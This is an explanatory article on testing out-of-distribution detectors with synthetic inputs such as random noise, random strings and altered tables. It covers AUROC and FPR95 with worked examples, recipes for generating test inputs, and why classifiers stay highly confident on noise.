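# Evaluating out-of-distribution detection with synthetic unfamiliar inputs

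## What is an unfamiliar input, and how is its detection scored?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs by kind of animal, or reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It assigns one of those classes to every input, even one that belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to recognise such inputs automatically, so that a person or another program can disregard the classifier's answer. Researchers often test it with synthetic inputs generated by a program, such as random noise, blank images or random strings of letters. These take little effort to produce and are obviously unlike the training data. It is much less clear whether a detector that flags them will also flag an unfamiliar photograph or sentence.

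A classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, has ten classes, 0 to 9, and none for "not a digit". Given an image of random grey values, it still outputs a digit, often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured an average confidence of 91% on one kind of noise.

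### From an image to a score

Layer by layer, the network converts the image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the image inside the network. The last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. The results are the logits, ten of them here, z_0 to z_9, and they can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_9))

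If nine of the logits are 0 and the logit for the digit 8 is 3, the 8 gets a probability of 69%. With a logit of 5 it gets 94%, and with 7 it gets 99%. The exponential grows so fast that modest differences between logits produce near-certainty. The ten probabilities also add up to 1 for any image, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. An image with weak evidence for every digit can therefore get the same probabilities as one with strong evidence for every digit.

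The largest of the ten probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a simple detector after observing that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones, even when it is misleadingly high for both. Most later detectors also compute a score S(x) for each input x, accept the input if S(x) is at least some threshold λ, and flag it otherwise. Some papers use the equivalent convention of flipping the sign, so that a high score marks an unfamiliar input. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 21 such scores, all of which work on a finished classifier without retraining it. Some use the logits, some measure how far the feature vector lies from those of the training data, and some combine the two.

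*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures unfamiliarity directly. A low MSP means the probability is spread over several known classes, and a large distance means the feature vector is unusual. Training a network only to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what makes a dog different. The network may therefore label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog happens to match trucks on the features that separate the two vehicles.

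### What counts as out-of-distribution

Hendrycks and Gimpel defined the task as detecting whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. A distribution here is the process that produces the inputs, including how often it produces each one. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead define OOD by content, so an image is OOD if its true label is not one of the classifier's classes.

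Random noise is OOD by either definition. A drawing of a dog, shown to a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and cats, is OOD by source but ID by content. Zhang and colleagues say the classifier should recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector built from several classifiers, follows the same rule because a classifier ought to be able to handle such images. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, counts many more inputs as OOD, including dogs of any breed missing from the training photographs.

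Researchers call the appearance of new classes a semantic shift. A covariate shift changes the style or quality of the inputs but not their classes, as when handwriting is replaced by type. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a camera system trained on daytime images and then used at night. Some inputs don't fit clearly into either category. If noise gradually covers a handwritten 7, the image loses quality until at some point it no longer shows a 7, and no definition fixes where that point lies. Neighbouring fields use other terms. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) explains that open-set recognition withholds some classes of a dataset during training and tests on them, while anomaly detection usually works without class labels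 and tolerates a few abnormal examples in the training data.

The same result can count as a success or a failure depending on how OOD is defined. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative, then used product reviews and snippets from professional film critics as OOD inputs. MSP separated both from the original reviews quite well. But a product review is still positive or negative, so under the class-based definition, flagging it is a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction on images by adding blurred, restyled and resampled pictures of known classes to the ID side and requiring detectors to separate only the new classes. All the methods they examined performed poorly, which suggests that the scores respond to changed appearance as well as to new content.

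Both definitions are reasonable. If the classifier labels the blurry dog correctly, flagging the image discards a good answer. But the classifier's accuracy was measured on images from the original source, and nobody knows in advance whether it will hold for images from a different camera. Applying either definition is harder in *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, because companies keep the training data of many such models secret. For those models, *OODBench* infers that data are OOD from a drop in performance. This is workable, but it makes it hard to test afterwards whether unfamiliar inputs cause errors, because the errors were used to identify the inputs as unfamiliar.

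### AUROC and FPR95, by hand

Suppose a detector has given these ten (invented) scores, with high scores meaning familiar:

| Handwritten digits (ID) | Noise images (OOD) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half. The five digits and five noise images form 25 pairs. The digits at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 each score higher than all five noise images, which accounts for 15 pairs. The digit at 0.90 scores higher than four, and the digit at 0.60 scores higher than two. The total is 21 of 25, an AUROC of 84%, compared with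 50% for guessing.

A detector with an AUROC close to 100% can still make bad mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested it on pictures of clothing, using the spread of the predicted probabilities as the score. The AUROC was 97%, but the network still labelled some items of clothing as digits with very high confidence.

AUROC is computed without a threshold, but a working detector needs one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, sets the threshold so that 95% of the ID inputs are accepted, then measures the share of OOD inputs that are accepted too. With only five digits, 95% rounds up to all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60, the score of one untidy digit. The noise images at 0.93, 0.80 and 0.70 also pass, so FPR95 is 3 out of 5, or 60%, where lower is better. If the untidy digit had scored 0.94, FPR95 would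 be 20% and AUROC 96%.

The name FPR95 also covers a different measure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat the OOD inputs as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. To catch all five noise images in the table, the detector has to flag every input scoring 0.93 or lower, which includes the digits at 0.90 and 0.60. This gives an FPR95 of 40%, while the version that counts accepted noise gives 60% on the same scores. If the top noise image scored 0.995 instead of 0.93, the false-alarm version would rise to 100% and the other would stay at 60%. AUROC would fall to 72%, and it is the same whichever group is treated as positive.

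*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) traced both versions through the literature and found that papers citing one another switch between the two without explanation. It proposed separate names, FPR95_ID and FPR95_OOD, after the group that counts as positive. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) had called the false-alarm version FNR@95. The OpenOOD benchmark treated ID inputs as positive in its first version (2022) but OOD inputs as positive in v1.5. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, so readers still have to check which version each paper uses.

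Hendrycks and colleagues had a practical reason for their version, since operators often want to catch nearly all anomalies with few false alarms. But setting that threshold requires a sample of the anomalies. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs requires only ID data and stays the same whatever inputs appear later.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures how far apart the two groups' scores are. A detector that gave every digit 0.51 and every noise image 0.50 would be perfect on both measures, but a tiny drift in its scores could ruin its performance. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) makes this objection using imaginary detectors with the same AUROC but quite different spreads of scores.

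### Near, far, and everything else

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also compared two real detectors, ODIN and SNGP, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. ODIN is a refinement of MSP, while SNGP changes the network so that its feature vectors preserve distances between inputs. Which detector did better depended on the unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, ODIN also accepted 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, and 50.9% of the house numbers from the SVHN dataset. SNGP accepted 14.1% and 5.0%, respectively.

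Benchmarks sort their OOD datasets into near and far, according to how closely the inputs resemble the training data. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. They first had to remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. Near OOD inputs can be very hard to detect. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, a standard distance score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

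ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for the datasets to be sorted by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how badly detectors performed on them, with the harder ones in the near group. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same split. MSP's AUROC on ImageNet is lower for the near group (76%) than for the far group (85%) partly because the groups were chosen this way. When datasets are sorted by meaning, the near group is not always harder. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, MSP scored 80% on the near group and 78% on the far group.

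Krumpl and colleagues put synthetic images in a separate group from near, far and "extreme" inputs (digits and clothing shown to an ImageNet classifier), although noise would seem to be as far as an input can get. Across 56 differently trained copies of one network, AUROC varied more on the extreme and synthetic groups than on the near one. A good result on noise with one copy and one detection score is therefore weak evidence that another copy or score will do well.

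Adding more test sets helps, but no collection of them can cover everything. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that for essentially any score there is some different source on which the detector does no better than chance. A score reduces a whole image to one number, and many images share each value, so one can build a source that produces each value exactly as often as the training source does, but from a different selection of images. The proof does not show that such sources are common, and many of them would be contrived. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that detection is impossible in general but learnable under certain conditions, for instance when the OOD images differ clearly from the ID images in both content and style.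 They advise designing different detectors for different situations rather than expecting a universal one.

Drawing from all possible images with equal probability is still a choice of source, and an odd one. There are about 10^1888 possible MNIST-sized pictures (28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey). Drawing evenly from them only requires picking an independent random shade for each pixel, and the result is uniform noise. In practice, such a draw will never produce a letter, a shoe or a badly scanned 7. Any other test set, synthetic or natural, also stands in for a source that nobody has seen yet.

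## Why test with random noise and random strings, and how are they made?

Collecting unfamiliar photographs is slow because somebody has to check that none of them shows a class the classifier knows. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each dataset commonly used as OOD inputs for ImageNet classifiers. Excluding unclear cases, 59.5% of the images from one dataset of places contained an ImageNet class, as did 57% from a dataset of species. Testing on these images penalises a classifier for correctly recognising an object. To get a clean set, the researchers checked every image themselves and ended up with 5,879.

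A program can make many noise images in seconds, and nobody has to check them for objects the classifier was trained to recognize, such as cats. Anyone who runs the same program with the same seed, the number that starts its random generator, gets the same images. The supply is also unlimited, which allows more precise estimates. If a detector accepts none of 400 noise images, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. If it accepts none of 400,000, that limit is a thousand times lower. The extra precision applies only to the kind of noise tested.

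Freshly made noise is also new to the network. Many image networks train on a larger collection of images before they learn their final classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that one such collection contained many of the classes they had used as unfamiliar. The overlap made little difference to their results, but researchers who test with natural images have to check for it.

### How rarely does a random string read as English?

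If each character is a letter or a space, there are 27^20 possible strings of 20 characters, or about 4 × 10^28 (2^95). We can estimate the share that reads as English from the entropy of English, which measures in bits how unpredictable each letter is. If English strings of a given length carry H bits in total, roughly 2^H of them account for most of what people write at that length. Characters drawn uniformly at random carry log2(27) ≈ 4.75 bits each, the maximum for 27 symbols.

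English text carries far less information per character than random strings. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter over sequences of 100 letters. It also lists later estimates of up to 1.77. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives an upper bound of 0.99 bits per character for a collection of Wikipedia articles. At 1.3 bits per character, 20 characters carry 26 bits, so there are about 67 million English strings of that length, or one in 6 × 10^20 of all possible strings.

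This exaggerates the rarity somewhat. The low estimates assume that a reader has already seen a long stretch of text, and the first letters of a short string have nothing before them. A more cautious calculation uses Shannon's short-range figures, which *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) reports: 4.03 bits for a letter on its own, 3.32 when the previous letter is known and 3.1 when the previous two are. Counting 3.1 bits for each of the remaining 18 characters gives

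4.03 + 3.32 + 18 × 3.1 ≈ 63 bits.

Even then only about one string in four billion qualifies, and many of those would merely look like English.

The argument is weaker for short strings. By the same figures, three characters of English carry about 10.5 bits out of a possible 14.3, so about one in 14 random three-character strings would pass as a fragment of English. A test made of very short random strings would therefore contain real words.

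The problem disappears for images because they have so many pixels, as the count of MNIST-sized pictures showed, but it returns when each input has only a few numbers. In the two-dimensional examples in *phepy* (Tyree, Rupp and colleagues, 2025), the training points lie around a line or a wavy circle, and an "OOD" point drawn uniformly can land among them. If the training data filled the whole space, every such point would be wrongly labeled OOD.

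### What failing and passing mean

Bitterwolf and colleagues call simple synthetic sets "OOD unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on software. They made 17 sets of 400 images. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 (here the share of synthetic images accepted) is above 10%. They recommend reporting the number of failed tests, which should be zero for a strong detector, and keeping these results out of any average, because an average can hide a complete failure on one test. For example, a camera with a covered lens produces black images, but a detector that accepted all black images and rejected every other synthetic image would have an average error of only 6% over the 17 tests.

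A failure on these tests is informative because the inputs are indisputably out of distribution and should be easy to detect. Several detectors that did well on photographs failed some of these tests.

Passing is much weaker evidence, because noise differs from photographs in so many ways that a detector can use almost any of them to tell the two apart. For example, a rule could measure only how much neighbouring pixels differ. In uniform noise the average difference is a third of the full brightness range, far more than in an ordinary photograph. The rule would reject all of the noise but accept the black image and nearly every unfamiliar animal.

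### Recipes for images

Photographs have regularities that a program can preserve or destroy separately. Their colours occur in certain proportions, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and edges separate areas, which in turn form objects. The common methods of making synthetic images differ mainly in which of these regularities they preserve.

| Input | Recipe | What it shares with photographs | What it lacks |
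|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Draw every colour value evenly from 0 to 1 | The permitted range of values | Natural colours, smooth areas, objects |
| Gaussian noise | Draw every value from a bell curve around mid-grey | Many medium values | Smooth areas, objects |
| Two-valued noise | Set every value to the minimum or maximum by a coin toss | Only the two extreme values | Intermediate shades, smooth areas, objects |
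| Shuffled pixels | Move the pixels of a photograph to random positions | The exact colours and their proportions | All spatial arrangement |
| Smoothed noise | Blur noise, then stretch its contrast | Gradual changes between neighbours | Sharp edges, objects |
| Blobs | Blur two-valued noise, then set all values below a cut-off to 0 | Connected patches with definite edges | Natural colours, recognisable shapes |
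| Single colour | Give every pixel the same colour | Similar neighbours, to excess | Any variation |
| Stripes | Fill bands with random colours | Flat areas and straight edges | Texture, objects |

Two-valued noise is usually called Rademacher noise when the values are −1 and 1, and Bernoulli noise when they are 0 and 1. Hendrycks and colleagues choose between them to match the classifier's input range. For Gaussian noise, Bitterwolf and colleagues vary the width of the bell curve between images, from 0.05 to 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. An image made with a width of 0.05 is almost plain grey. At 0.5, about a third of the values fall outside the scale and the program clips them to 0 or 1, making the image more like two-valued noise.

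The type of random noise can affect a result a good deal, so a description of the test needs to specify it. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on their MNIST classifier, it separated the digits from uniform noise with an AUROC of 99%, but from Gaussian noise with only 90%.

Smoothed noise needs its contrast stretched because blurring averages many independent values, which leaves every pixel close to mid-grey. A blur with a width of 10 pixels, the narrowest that Bitterwolf and colleagues use for smoothed noise, reduces the typical deviation from about 74 grey levels (out of 255) to about 2. Without stretching, the test images would be nearly plain grey. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use much smaller images and blur them by 1 to 2.5 pixels. They make half of their images from uniform noise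 and half from shuffled training images, and stretch the contrast of both. They also use this noise to train classifiers.

Image size matters for the same reason. Many classifiers first shrink their input, usually by averaging neighbouring pixels, which lowers the contrast of noise made at full size. Bitterwolf and colleagues give their synthetic images the sizes and file formats of randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, so that synthetic and real images go through the same processing.

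Some methods preserve much more of the original image. To choose settings during development, Hendrycks and colleagues cut an ID image into 16 equal patches and rearrange them, average two ID images pixel by pixel, or invert the colours. The rearranged patches keep their local texture and edges, and one may still show a cat's face. It is therefore unclear whether such an image is OOD under the class-based definition, whereas an image with its individual pixels shuffled clearly is.

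### Recipes for text, and the tokenizer

Most current text classifiers take tokens as input rather than letters. A tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed list that typically has tens of thousands of entries. Common words have their own tokens, but the tokenizer breaks an unknown string into short fragments, some of them single letters. "The film was wonderful" has 22 characters and usually becomes four tokens, while 22 random letters may become a dozen or more.

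The simplest way to make a random string is to draw characters at random. If the 26 letters and the space are equally likely, spaces are so rare that the "words" average 26 letters. Drawing characters by their frequency in English gives more plausible word lengths and fewer q's, but still hardly any real words.

Random token strings are made by drawing tokens directly from the tokenizer's vocabulary instead of generating random characters. The network can represent every token drawn, but rare tokens appear far more often than in real text. If 30,000 tokens are equally likely, "the" appears on average once in 30,000 positions, whereas in English it is roughly one word in twenty.

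Drawing words by their frequency corrects this. If the frequencies come from film reviews, the result is full of "the", "film" and "acting", with no grammar and no connection between one word and the next. Shuffling a real sentence preserves more, because only the order of the words changes. Readers can often still tell what a shuffled review is about and whether the writer liked the film, so a classifier that labels a shuffled favourable review "positive" has arguably made no mistake.

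Short sentences are a poor choice for shuffling because the result may still be English. The four words of "the film was wonderful" have 24 possible orders, including the original, "wonderful was the film" and "was the film wonderful".

Some classifiers are unaffected by word order. Hendrycks and Gimpel's film-review classifier represented each review by the average of its word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for its words. Shuffling the words leaves the average unchanged, so any detection score computed from it is the same for the original and the shuffled review. The AUROC for telling shuffled reviews from the originals is therefore exactly 50%.

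A tokenizer splits random characters into more tokens than real text with the same number of characters, and those tokens were rare in the classifier's training data. These differences have little to do with meaning, but a detector may flag the string for its token count alone. Long inputs can also exceed the network's limit, which is 512 tokens for BERT, a widely used language network from 2018, and the program then usually cuts off the excess. Some tokenizers instead replace a very long unbroken string with a single marker for an unknown word, so a test input of several hundred random letters can reach the classifier as one token.

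A researcher can control for length by giving each synthetic input as many tokens as a real one, and for rarity by sampling tokens in proportion to their frequency in the training data. If a detector flags random characters but accepts frequency-matched tokens of the same length, it was probably reacting to rare tokens rather than to the absence of meaning.

The program should count the tokens after it tokenizes the string, because the number can change. If it draws the tokens "to" and "day", joins them as text and tokenizes that text, it may get the single token "today". Feeding the drawn tokens directly to the network avoids this.

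### Recipes for tables

A simple test for a table of measurements is to multiply one column by a large factor. For example, multiplying every patient's weight by 1,000 turns 70 into 70,000, which imitates weights entered in grams where the model expects kilograms. This changes only the column's scale and its relation to the other columns. The values in the other columns and the order of the patients by weight stay the same.

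The change is enormous for most models. Programs commonly rescale each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the average weight is 70 kg and the standard deviation is 15 kg, the new value lies about 4,660 standard deviations above the average. A detector that misses it has a serious fault, but catching it is little evidence that the detector would notice a patient whose weight is wrong by 20 kg.

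Scaling a column doesn't change its zeros. If most patients have no previous hospital admissions, scaling the admissions column leaves most rows unchanged, and the test wrongly counts them as OOD.

A subtler method shuffles each column separately. Every value still occurs in the real data, but a row may combine an adult's height with a baby's weight. With few columns, some of the shuffled rows will again be ordinary.

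### From real data to noise in small steps

Each of these recipes produces an endpoint. A graded series moves in steps from a real input towards that endpoint, so testers can see where a detector's score begins to change.

Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, made 40 to 80 copies of a test set, ranging from an untouched first copy to a last copy of pure noise. For text, they gave each word a probability p of being swapped for a random word from the model's vocabulary, which kept the number of words the same. They raised p evenly from 0 in the first copy to 1 in the last. In a 20-word text, p = 0.1 replaces two words on average.

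For images they made two series. One adds Gaussian noise of increasing strength, then restores the original average brightness and contrast. Without that correction, the network might react to larger pixel values and not to the lost content. The other moves every pixel x towards a constant c near the image's average:

new value = (1 − α)x + αc

As α rises from 0 to 1, the contrast fades until one flat colour remains.

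The series show whether the same confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on different inputs. Qadeer and colleagues trained BERT to sort newsgroup messages by topic. They grouped the topics into pairs, gave each pair one label, and trained on only one topic from each pair, so that messages on the other topic were unfamiliar but still had a "correct" answer. On those messages, average confidence was 87% but accuracy was only 7%. At the point in the noise series where average confidence was also 87%, accuracy was 59%.

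Part of this gap comes from the set-up. A message with a few random words added keeps its old topic, while the label for an unfamiliar topic depends on how the researchers paired the topics. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the unfamiliar data were closely related to the training data, and the two accuracies nearly matched, at 51% and 52%. Still, the comparison shows that a fall in confidence measured on noise can't be converted directly into an expected error rate on other unfamiliar text.

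Confidence did not always fall steadily. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it rose again as the images approached a single colour, and for an MNIST classifier, it approached 100% at the end of both image series. A test that used only the real images and one intermediate level of noise could miss this.

A graded series, such as the handwritten 7 that noise gradually covers, has no fixed point where the input stops being ID. Calculating an AUROC requires choosing where to divide the series into ID and OOD inputs, and the result depends on that choice. Qadeer and colleagues largely avoid this problem by plotting confidence and accuracy along the whole series.

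### Inputs from a search or a generative model

Two other kinds of artificial input need separate treatment. The first comes from a search that uses the classifier's own output. Hein and colleagues start from a noise image and repeatedly adjust its pixels, by at most 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, to maximize the classifier's confidence. The result still has no structure resembling a real image, but it is no longer a random draw. Random sampling estimates how often a kind of noise gets past a detector. A search can find a bad input even if random sampling never would, but the share of searches that succeed doesn't measure how often ordinary noise gets past the detector. The images also depend on the classifier that guided the search, so they aren't a fixed test for all classifiers.

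The other kind is realistic output from a generative model, a program trained to produce images or text resembling its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an earlier method that trains such a generator alongside the classifier to produce images near the boundaries between classes. In their own 2018 comparison, they left out larger photographs and text because their generators could not produce them reliably. Generators have since become far better, but a convincing generated picture may show something the classifier was trained to recognize, such as a cat. Somebody then has to check the images, which removes one of the main advantages of synthetic inputs.

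## How confident are image classifiers on random noise, and why?

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small digit classifier with three fully connected layers of 256 units each. Its average confidence was 91% on Gaussian noise, higher than its 86% average on digits it misclassified. They also trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared noise with photographs of scenes.

| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence | AUROC of MSP |
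|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 56% | 91% |

A classifier with a hundred classes and no evidence for any of them should give each class a probability of 1%. The CIFAR-100 network gave its top class 77% on noise but only 56% on scenes, even though the scenes have the edges, textures and smooth areas of its training photographs. Confidence is therefore a poor measure of how much an image resembles the training data.

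### How a detector can work when confidence is this high

AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores rank the images. If every noise image got exactly 91% confidence and nine in ten digits got more, the AUROC would be 90%. Digit classifiers typically give most real digits a confidence very close to 100%. The MNIST network of Hein and colleagues averaged 99.1% on its test digits, so 91% would be low for a digit.

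The imaginary detector would still be useless at a common operating point, the threshold that accepts 95% of the digits. One digit in ten scores no higher than 91%, so this threshold can't be above 91%, and every noise image passes. Real scores are more spread out, but an AUROC of 90% doesn't guarantee a usable threshold.

Average confidence doesn't determine the AUROC. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was higher on noise than on scenes, yet MSP separated noise from CIFAR-10 photographs slightly better than it separated scenes from them. This can happen if most scenes get low confidence but a few get 99%, because those few score higher than many CIFAR-10 photographs.

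Detection depends just as much on the classifier's confidence on familiar images. Both CIFAR networks averaged 77% confidence on noise, but the AUROC was 97% for the CIFAR-10 network and 88% for the CIFAR-100 network. The CIFAR-100 network misclassified 21% of its test photographs, compared with 5% for the CIFAR-10 network, and it presumably gave many of them modest confidence, so more of them scored below the noise. For two ImageNet classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs is an MSP of only 38%, so a noise image with 40% confidence would be accepted as familiar. No single cut-off, such as 90%, can therefore work for every classifier.

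### Results depend on the noise and on the network

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues measured MSP on three kinds of synthetic image, averaging over ten runs. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by their false-alarm version of FPR95.

| Classifier trained on | Gaussian noise | Two-valued noise | Blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.2% / 5.4% | 98.6% / 4.4% | 98.9% / 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% / 14.4% | 79.9% / 47.6% | 94.5% / 16.2% |
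| CIFAR-100 | 64.7% / 54.3% | 79.4% / 39.0% | 75.3% / 58.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 33.7% / 72.6% | 62.0% / 51.7% | 48.2% / 79.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 72.2% / 37.1% | 47.7% / 60.4% | 41.9% / 73.7% |

The CIFAR-10 detector has to flag nearly half of all real photographs to catch 95% of the two-valued noise, but only 14% to catch the same share of Gaussian noise. With CIFAR-100, two-valued noise is the easier of the two to detect. A detector's result on one kind of noise is therefore a poor guide to its result on another.

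Several of the AUROCs are below 50%. On Tiny ImageNet, a random Gaussian noise image gets higher confidence than a random photograph from the dataset about two times in three. Flipping the sign of the score would therefore detect this noise better, but it would ruin the detector for most natural unfamiliar images, which get lower confidence than the Tiny ImageNet photographs.

The CIFAR-100 result on Gaussian noise is also 23 points worse than the 88% reported in 2016. Both networks were 40-layer wide residual networks, a standard design for small photographs, but the later one was half as wide and had a different training schedule. The noise may have differed too. Such a large gap between similar set-ups is consistent with *One Model, Many Behaviors*, where results on synthetic images varied widely among the 56 trained copies.

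Hein and colleagues tested normally trained networks on smoothed noise. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence was 82.5% on this noise and 94.9% on real test photographs. The AUROC was 82.7%, and the threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs also accepted 82% of the noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a much higher AUROC of 97% on unsmoothed noise. Smoothing may therefore make noise harder to detect, although the two studies also used different networks.

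The MNIST network in the same study averaged only 46% confidence on smoothed noise and had an AUROC of 99.8%. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. The 91% confidence figure therefore describes one network on one kind of noise, and doesn't hold for digit classifiers in general.

More recent measurements don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 22 detectors, including MSP, on classifiers for images from an industrial sorting machine. Their test sets include 25 kinds of synthetic image. They conclude that detection remains unsolved even for unfamiliar images that seem easy to detect, such as everyday photographs shown to a classifier of grains and nuts.

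*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tested MSP in a setting closer to ordinary use, with photographs degraded by noise. MSP separated an ImageNet classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 85%. A score based on the largest logit reached 84%, and ReAct, which clips unusually large features, reached only 24%. This task differs from detecting pure noise, since a noisy photograph of a dog still has a correct label. But the ten-year-old MSP baseline did better than several methods meant to replace it. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found in 2023 that many detectors did not consistently improve on MSP.

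### Large logits without evidence

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If one logit exceeds nine equal rivals by 4.6, its class gets

exp(4.6) / (exp(4.6) + 9) ≈ 99.5 / 108.5 ≈ 92%.

With 99 equal rivals, the same lead gives 50%, and reaching 77% takes a lead of 5.8.

One logit can lead the others by a wide margin even if nothing in the image looks like a digit. Ten random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 will typically be spaced roughly like 7.7, 5.0, 3.3, 1.9, 0.6, −0.6, −1.9, −3.3, −5.0 and −7.7. If these were the logits, the top class would get a probability of 92%, even though the numbers are random. If we divide all ten by five, it gets only 32%. The confidence on a meaningless input therefore depends heavily on the overall scale of the logits.

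Training tends to increase that scale. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. When the correct class's score leads each of nine other classes by 4.6, the loss is 0.087, and when the lead is 9.1, the loss is 0.001. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by enlarging the leads long after the network classifies every training image correctly. The loss does not favor small leads on images outside the training set.

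Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the growth somewhat. Hein and colleagues used it for all their networks, but their CIFAR-10 network still averaged 82.5% confidence on smoothed noise.

The output is close to uniform only if all the logits are nearly equal. With ten classes, raising one logit 0.8 above nine equal others doubles the top probability from 10% to 20%. A network that never trained on noise is unlikely to produce ten nearly equal logits for it.

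### A ReLU network far from its training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that for a large family of networks, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as inputs move farther from the training data. These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. Every layer except the last then applies the ReLU, and the last layer's outputs are the logits.

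The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU is either off (it outputs 0) or on (it passes its input through). As long as no unit switches, the network is a series of weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, and there are finitely many regions because there are finitely many patterns.

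For any input x, the scaled input αx moves in a straight line away from the origin as α grows. For images, the origin is the all-black picture. The regions are convex, meaning that each contains the straight line between any two of its points. The path therefore can't leave a region and return later, because the points in between would also belong to that region. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

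Inside that last region, the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α·s_k + a_k,

where s_k is the slope for that class in the direction of x and a_k is a constant. Let class m have the largest slope. Its lead over class k is α(s_m − s_k) + (a_m − a_k), which grows without limit as α increases, whatever the constants are. The softmax probability of class m therefore approaches 100%.

A network with one input x and two classes, A and B, is enough to show the steps. It has two hidden units, h_1 = max(0, x) and h_2 = max(0, 4 − x), and its logits are z_A = h_1 and z_B = 2h_2. Suppose all its training inputs lie between 0 and 4.

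| Input x | z_A | z_B | Top class and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | B, 99.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | A, 73.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | A, 98.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | A, 99.995% |

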